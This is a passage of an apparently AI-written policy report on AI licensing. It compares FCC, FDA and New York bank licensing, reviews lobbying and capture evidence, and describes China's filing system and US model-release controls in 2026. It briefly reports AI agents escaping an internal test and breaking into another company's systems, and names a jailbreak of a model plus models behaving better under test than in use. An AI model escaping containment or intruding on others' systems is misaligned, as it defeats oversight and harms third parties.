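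Other companies have given in without a fight. Verizon, Paramount, AT&T and several others agreed to drop their diversity programs to get the FCC's approval for mergers, according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026). Some voters will like that result and dislike the treatment of Kimmel, and others the reverse, but the FCC's power to block mergers let it obtain concessions on how companies treat their employees.

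### Drug approval

The FDA has at least as much power over a drug company as the FCC has over a broadcaster, yet many people credit the FDA with making medicine more scientific. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval of thalidomide despite pressure from the manufacturer. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress then required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works.

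In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether the agency's methods would suit AI. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether to approve a product. The two powers reinforce each other. A drug company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. It also wants a good reputation with the agency, since its future profits depend on drugs that don't have approval yet.

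The FDA has much less influence over a company after approving its drug. Companies made 85 commitments to do further studies of drugs that the agency approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. Anyone who doubts that AI developers would keep their promises after release could cite this as a reason to require approval beforehand.

But the same dependence on future approvals could make a company reluctant to offend the politicians above the agency, who can overrule it. In 2011, for example, the health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, and a federal judge reversed her in 2013. Carpenter and Ezell also take no position on whether approval regulation is the best way to regulate drugs. The FDA's critics have long argued that it delays useful medicines.

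The FDA's scientific standards developed along with pharmacology and statistics, and cancer researchers at another government institute shaped the agency's ideas about testing a drug in phases. Outside scientists also help design and analyze the trials. An official who wanted to reject a good drug for political reasons would have to explain away data that many other experts understand.

Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that make this possible, and they doubt that frontier AI meets them:

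- The regulator must know what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, but a customer can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to other software, and the result may be more dangerous than the version that officials tested.
- Tests must measure the risk. Doctors know how to look for liver damage. AI testers mostly look for harms that somebody has already imagined, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. Banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none assumed a bad enough fall in house prices.
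- The regulator must be able to see the work. It is hard to run a clinical trial in secret. AI developers share much less, and the government has nothing like the more than 60,000 examiners who check US banks.
- Unapproved products must stay out of use. A failed drug sits on a shelf and endangers few people, while somebody can steal an unreleased model and run it.

They don't think these problems are permanent, since large training runs are hard to hide and testing may improve. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable. It argues that approval regulation for frontier AI deserves serious consideration, but also that several preparations should be well under way first. The two papers differ more on how soon to aim for a working system than on what one requires.

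Altman told the Senate that a few developers would be easier to watch. Carpenter and Ezell go further, suggesting that approval regulation may partly depend on an industry having few firms, though they say there is no proof of this. This should worry critics of concentration because, if they are right, a government that wanted its AI licenses to work would have a reason to welcome an industry with few developers, even if the license itself cost almost nothing.

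### What made abuse easier

New York provides the best evidence about the effects of discretion because it regulated the same industry, banking, in two ways. The legislature chartered five times as many banks after 1829 as in the eight years before, but the ruling party still gave the charters to its friends. A law ended this favoritism by taking away officials' discretion over who could open a bank.

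For AI, this remedy would need a test as easy to check as a bank's collateral. The FDA can work without such a test because outsiders can examine the evidence it judges. An AI regulator without good tests would be more like the FCC deciding what is in the public interest. Better testing would therefore protect developers from officials as well as the public from dangerous models.

Scarce licenses also give officials more to offer as favors. The FDA can approve one company's drug without turning down another's, so it has less to offer. Broadcast licenses are scarce because radio spectrum is limited, but New York's legislators chose to limit the number of bank charters. An AI law that licensed every developer who passed the tests would be more like drug approval, while one that capped the number of frontier developers would give officials something like a bank charter to hand out.

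Politicians also have much more reason to interfere with a license when the licensee publishes opinions. A president is more likely to care what a chatbot tells voters than what is printed on a bottle of pills, so in this respect AI licensing is more like broadcast licensing than drug licensing. A law could limit officials to considering dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. That would help, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because an official who disliked a chatbot's politics could still ask for another test of its biology knowledge. The FCC's stated reason for reviewing ABC's licenses was also something other than speech.

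These cases don't show how often governments abuse licenses. Historians study the Stationers and the Albany Regency because they were scandalous, and people cite the FDA because it is a famous success. Few people write about the majority of licensing bodies, which are neither scandalous nor famous. To estimate how often abuse occurs, a researcher would have to list many licensing bodies before knowing how each one behaved, and then follow them over decades.

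Even a single agency's record can be hard to judge. If ABC's account is right, the FCC had the power to order early license renewals but went more than fifty years without using it, until one chairman did. The record looks good when counted by year, but the power was available the whole time and a single chairman was enough to use it.

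## Interviews, lobbying records and polls on who benefits from licensing

New York's bank charters and the FCC's dispute with ABC are cases of politicians using licenses for their own ends. Companies can also influence a regulator to serve their interests. AI companies already lobby over future rules, so researchers can look for regulatory capture before any AI license exists. They have mostly found companies pushing for weak rules, and much less evidence of companies seeking strict rules to shut out competitors.

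### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. They didn't approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed people a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most in AI.

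Agenda-setting, which means influencing what problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They also published their own safety policies, which could become the starting point for a law. Advocacy, which includes dinners and private meetings as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. Ten interviews covered influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power. Nine covered information management, where a company withholds what it knows or releases only the favorable parts. One interviewee cited how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.

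Much of this influence comes from companies knowing more than officials do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on regulating new technology, describes lawmakers who recognize their ignorance and ask the dominant companies for help, even though those companies have a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without corruption. A licensing body would have the same difficulty, since many of the people who could write its tests work for the companies that would have to pass them.

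Staff also move between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024. Some expected many more once regulation took effect, because a company's survival could then depend on how a single line was interpreted. A license requirement would make interpretation matter this much.

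Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said developers weren't trying to build barriers because they hadn't yet turned AI into a successful business, though OpenAI and Anthropic since have. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. That view supports the earlier point that a license would add little to concentration while training stays that expensive.

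But weak rules can still create barriers to entry. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require whatever they already do, so that they pay almost nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. A license based on such a test would be bad for both sides of the dispute, because it would make models little safer and newcomers would still have to pay to meet it.

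The study can't establish how common these practices are. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly for convenience, and the number of people who mention a channel is a poor measure of how well it works. The researchers also count companies' influence as capture only if it produced a policy that harms the public, which excludes failed lobbying. Most interviewees did not think US AI policy had reached the point of capture.

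In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation is excessive or stifles innovation were among the most common, along with violations and disputed readings of existing laws. These findings agree with the interviews about which way companies push. But they are weak evidence that the companies succeed, because a company can argue that a rule stifles innovation without persuading anyone, and sometimes the argument is correct.

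### What lobbying records contain

Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Anthropic registered to lobby the US government for the first time in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a record high for the company. Meta still spends far more. Its quarterly spending rose from $5.1 million to $5.9 million over the same three years; the later figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

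Industry totals are rougher. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for that quarter, but their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a different accounting method. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) used a wider count and found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

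POGO notes that some of the AI companies favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more careful, saying in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

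The filings list topics but don't always show what a company wants. For example, OpenAI's lobbyists discussed antitrust protection for competitors that share information, but its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that he didn't think rivals needed a waiver to talk about safety. The company may want protection for something else, or it may only want the existing law confirmed.

Spending on lobbying doesn't show that a company got what it wanted, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes. AI companies tried and failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Comparing successive drafts of a bill with what companies had asked for would give better evidence of influence, though lawmakers might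 have made the same changes anyway.

### What OpenAI has asked for since 2023

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties without requiring a license, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Exame notes that in March 2025 the company proposed relief from regulation in exchange for working with the US government. That May, Altman told the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

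A cynic could say that OpenAI supports regulation until a bill is about to pass, then opposes it. The license Altman described in 2023 was for future models, while SB 1047 would soon have applied to OpenAI. A national law could also let the company escape stricter state laws by replacing them. And mandatory rules might require only testing and reporting, not a license. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

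A more generous reading is that OpenAI reasonably preferred one national law to fifty different ones, and changed its mind about the danger after its own agents attacked another company. Neither reading fits the idea that OpenAI has wanted licensing all along to keep out rivals. It turned against pre-approval in 2025, soon after DeepSeek showed how cheaply a competitor could train a leading model. A barrier to entry would have been most useful then, although an American license might have slowed OpenAI without stopping a Chinese company.

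Smaller companies lobby for their own advantage too. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed to Cédric O, a former French official known for criticizing the technology industry. He co-founded the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

### The accusation that safety is a moat

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written about his fears of AI. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

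Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The company also issued a statement, quoted by Market Briefs, about speaking honestly about AI's risks and benefits and working with anyone serious about getting it right. In these replies, Anthropic defended its motives but didn't address whether the state laws hurt startups, which could be true even if the company is sincere.

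Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar accusation on 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that companies asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." Ferguson named no company and said he was giving his personal opinion. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver to let rivals coordinate it.

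A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because established companies have more to gain from a barrier to entry when newcomers are nearly able to compete.

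A slowdown could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on who has to take part. Smaller companies can catch up if only the leaders slow down, but if everyone has to, the leaders keep their places and those with the most customers keep earning. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver. He competes with those companies, so he has an interest too, but that doesn't weaken his objection.

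The economist Bruce Yandle described this mixture of motives in 1983. When a community banned liquor sales on Sundays, Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons and bootleggers because their legal competitors had to close. In his account, a regulation does well politically when one group can defend it as right and another stands to profit. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and established developers the bootleggers. The same person can be both, since someone who fears a catastrophe may also own shares in a company that would benefit from a license. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

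Opponents of licensing also have allies who profit. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who opposed what it considered misguided technology regulation. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture that serve the accuser's interests, and they cite a study of Boston in which such accusations helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire business.

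Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a license would concentrate power, and the details of a proposal are better evidence. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would favor expensive requirements for everyone, tests modeled on its own procedures, and a seat on the body that writes the tests. A company that mainly wanted safety should accept easier terms for small developers whose models pose little danger, and tests it might fail.

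### What polls say about pre-approval and trust

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed about 3,600 registered voters in early 2024, giving them short briefings and arguments on both sides before asking their opinion. About four in five said AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and health care, should have to pass a government test before use. This requirement is a form of pre-approval, but it applies to particular uses of AI, not to training or releasing a frontier model.

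In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Many Americans therefore seem to want officials to check AI before use even though they doubt those officials will do it well. They may think a mediocre check is better than none, or they may have a different agency in mind from the one they would get.

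Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack and before US officials began approving model releases, so opinion may have changed. They also don't show how much people care about concentration. Someone can support a safety test without agreeing to let officials decide which companies may build AI. A pollster could learn more by describing the same license to two random halves of a national sample and telling only one half that it might leave fewer companies in the market. If support barely differed between the halves, critics could no longer assume that people favor licensing only because they haven't heard about that risk.

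## China's registration system for generative AI

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register with the internet regulator before offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. More than a thousand services have registered, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that pre-approval leaves only a few developers. But the required tests mostly cover what an AI may say, and they give the state a great deal of control over every company that passes.

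### Which services need approval

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They cover both apps and APIs, which let other companies' software use a model. Seven central government bodies issued the rules, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet.

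These services need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator only if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The Measures don't define this phrase. A chatbot open to everyone probably qualifies and a program that drafts invoices probably doesn't, but officials have a lot of discretion.

China's rules exempt companies, universities and other organizations while they research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size under these rules, and its staff can use it. China in effect licenses only deployment to the mainland public. The rules don't address theft of a model before release or dangerous internal use, two of the reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave for regulating training.

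Officially the procedure is a filing, and the Measures mention permits separately, for services that need one under another law. In practice it works much like a license, because a company has to submit evidence and wait for the regulator to complete the filing. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, officials can order it to suspend the service.

### Two filings and a local registration

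A chatbot usually needs two filings. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Algorithm filing, the older procedure, began in March 2022 with the algorithms that recommend content to users, and a second set of rules extended it to synthetic text, voices and images in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide to the rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). An app that only recommends videos needs an algorithm filing but not a generative AI filing.

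An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through an easier process, in which its developer registers it with the local internet office and the national office doesn't handle the case. Once a service is live, the provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number where users can see them.

### The security assessment

The company's main evidence is a report on its safety assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), guidance from a national standards committee, let a company do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The company had to mark each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable, and attach proof. If it did the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the legal review had to sign the report. A company that missed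 a requirement could explain how it planned to comply later, and the report's conclusion would then be partial compliance. The guidance didn't specify how officials should handle such a report, which left the decision to them.

A national standard based on that guidance took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values," such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

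The company writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks and updates them monthly. Testers then draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all the listed risks.

Two more sets of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. A company therefore can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid politics altogether.

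A company must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy," and keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated every week. In a note to the English translation, the editor questions how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

The standard fixes only percentages and minimum samples, so it limits an official's discretion less than a fully fixed examination would. No part of the Chinese test is as easy to check as the collateral of a New York bank. Somebody still has to judge whether an answer harms the national image, and one of the 31 risks is any other content that the law prohibits.

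AI companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which raises the earlier worry about companies writing their own tests. Younger companies such as MiniMax and 01.AI also took part, so drafting wasn't limited to the largest firms.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing cut the average to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance. That is the city's own figure, and companies elsewhere may wait longer. A two-month wait would cost the startup in the earlier medical-device comparison $20 million.

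### How many services have been approved

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a generative AI filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier official counts in the table come from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

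| End of | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Foreign brands can complete filings too. According to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple did so that November for its Apple Intelligence features for tablets and laptops.

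These numbers refute the strongest version of the critics' claim, that pre-approval by itself closes a market. The CAC lets in dozens of AI services every month, unlike the Civil Aeronautics Board with airlines. The filing requirement could still keep some services out. Nobody knows how many services China would have without it, and the official announcements include only completed filings, not rejected or abandoned applications.

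The totals also don't show how many frontier developers China has. ABC Color points out that they don't equal the number of models or companies. One company can file several services, and a firm that adapted someone else's model for a narrow purpose may count the same as one that trained its own. China could have 1,245 approved services and only a handful of developers near the frontier, and the cost of training might explain that just as well as the filing rules.

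The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) counted more than 200 filed models in the city in January, or 30 percent of the national total. That share is not evidence that officials there favor local firms, because China's AI industry is itself concentrated in a few places. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin, counts more than 6,600 AI companies nationwide and estimates that Beijing, Shanghai and the provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong account for over 80 percent of the industry by size.

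Local registration probably helps small developers most, because they can build on an approved model without going through the national procedure. It also makes them dependent on that model. If officials forced a popular model offline, every application that relied on it would stop working or need a new model.

### Political control over many companies

A government can control what its licensees publish even when there are many of them. England's press licensers relied on a single guild, but China applies the same content rules to more than a thousand services. These services can compete hard on price and quality and still give similar answers about the Communist Party.

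After approval, a provider must still screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and employ enough staff to monitor the service and keep up with national policy. The 2024 guidance set the limit at three forbidden entries in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company choose its own limit. The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a phone or laptop. The device must check the model's answers against a keyword library, log safety events, and update its keywords when it connects to the internet.

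Companies have to build much of the control into the model itself, because the 90 percent pass rate applies to the model's original output, before any filtering. They can't train an unrestricted model and rely on a filter to remove the forbidden answers. HRIC (2026), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, likewise describes political requirements as increasingly part of how AI systems are designed. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that a 2024 draft of the standard addressed some cybersecurity problems but focused mainly on content the Party finds objectionable.

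These requirements are good evidence of what the state wants, but weaker evidence of how chatbots behave in daily use. They also make refusals hard to interpret. A researcher testing a model that just meets the standard would find that it refuses 95 percent of questions from the first refusal set and 5 percent from the second. Neither number would measure censorship well, because a model may answer a question about Chinese history with the official version. A better study would put the same questions to Chinese and foreign models, in Chinese and in English, and use graders who don't know which model wrote each answer to check for refusals, omissions and false statements. Comparing a company's public chatbot with its downloadable model would help to separate what the company trained into the model from what its filters add.

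The CAC can command every licensee on political content, like the body in the earlier model of capture, but these rules do not let it order a company to install a secretly disloyal model. The Chinese case therefore gives little support to the critics' claim that licensing leaves few developers, and much more to their claim that it gives officials discretionary control.

### Why Chinese companies can still publish open weights

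DeepSeek and Moonshot have released several open-weight models with more than a trillion parameters, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国生成式AI用户突破7亿人 普及率超过五成* (2026). The filing system can accommodate these releases because it regulates services to the mainland public. The Chinese central government's definition of a provider covers apps and APIs but doesn't mention model weights that people download and run themselves. On the most natural reading, anyone who uses the weights to offer a public chatbot in China has to file, but a user in Brazil doesn't.

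China's system is one way to handle open-weight models, which have no single party to license. Officials can license each company that builds a public service on the weights, without regulating the weights themselves. This works reasonably well for controlling what the Chinese public reads, but it would do very little against a terrorist who downloads a dangerous model and runs it in private.

Publishing the weights also weakens political control abroad. A user who runs the model independently avoids the company's keyword filters. The effects of political training remain in the weights if the company publishes the same model it tested, but a user with some skill can reduce them through fine-tuning.

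### What the filing system can't explain

The Chinese state controlled the media and had great influence over private companies long before 2023, so it isn't possible to say how much of the censorship comes from requiring approval. The Interim Measures make all providers, including those that don't need to file, responsible for content and require them to stop and report illegal output. A company that faced only those duties would probably censor its chatbot too. The same procedure might also lead to much less political control in a democracy with independent courts, although the FCC's treatment of ABC is a reason not to assume so.

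Enforcement after release is extensive. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the regulator took action against more than 14,000 products that broke the rules in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. That is over six times the number of services and applications on both official lists in October. The figure doesn't show how many of the products had skipped the filing, but it suggests that pre-approval covers only part of what officials police.

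The system is still changing. New rules for AI that imitates human companionship and conversation took effect in July 2026, and the first service announced in that category completed its filing in September or October. In July, the regulator also announced filings for seven services that run on mobile phones, and three more followed in the autumn. China's main planning agency says it is speeding up work on a general AI law, which could give the interim rules a firmer basis or replace them.

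So far, the changes have not brought the system closer to the licenses that people worried about catastrophe have in mind. The 2024 guidance told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits those passages. Its 31 risks include promoting terrorism, but it doesn't require testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. Such a test would need different experts and probably much more time, so Beijing's two-month average is a poor guide to how long a frontier developer would wait for a license that required one.

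## How the United States came to approve model releases in 2026

In 2026, US officials began deciding when companies could release their most capable models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. They worked through private letters, informal requests and a framework they have not published. China's internet regulator also approves AI services, but under public rules.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

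Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use." On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

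In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label that officials usually reserve for foreign adversaries (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The Pentagon set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products from its systems and told contractors not to use them in defense work. Anthropic could still release models and sell them to everyone else. But Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law expert at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract gives "a huge amount of power" to the agency that negotiates the contract.

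Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation because the statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," and Anthropic had only enforced the limits in its contract. She also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

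On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that this includes training a model to refuse certain tasks, even with good motives. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's warning in dissent that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat."

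Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling. Meanwhile, it has a permanent injunction against one designation, but the other remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026).

### Mythos and the June executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company gave access only to a limited group of organizations. Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government.

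No public document identifies a law that allowed the White House to make this decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that one existed but thought Anthropic was wise not to find out what would happen if it went ahead. Some of the firms hoping for access were European, and he wondered whether officials were worried about security or annoyed with Europe. He also cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who thought this refusal did little harm but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favor companies with connections.

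Until then, the government had tested models without deciding whether companies could release them. By May, five developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test their models, but the tests carried no consequences. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have gone further than the one he finally signed. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

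Trump signed the scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary review process. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners," whom officials would help choose. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) places this period before release to the partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often misdescribed it as 30 days before public release.

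The section on these reviews ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A department that already had the power under another statute could therefore still block a model, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

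Some critics thought the order did too little. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, complained about what it still allowed companies to release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

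### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block all foreigners from using two models it had just released, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably separate foreign customers from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

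The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export, as the department has often done with chip companies selling to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the authority familiar but the breadth of its use unprecedented, since the letter covered every foreign national in the world. Lutnick cited a section of the export regulations and a provision on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Kim (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that Lutnick said he worried military intelligence officers in countries such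 as China and Russia might use the models.

This was a license requirement in the strict sense, because serving a foreigner without permission would have been unlawful. Serving Americans remained legal, but the distinction had little practical value for a company that sells one service worldwide.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Officials had told the company about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It also said applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

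Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned White House officials that researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, wouldn't confirm this at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed, S&P Global (2026) reports, that the letter had gone out without interagency review, which is normal for an export license application but not required for a private letter.

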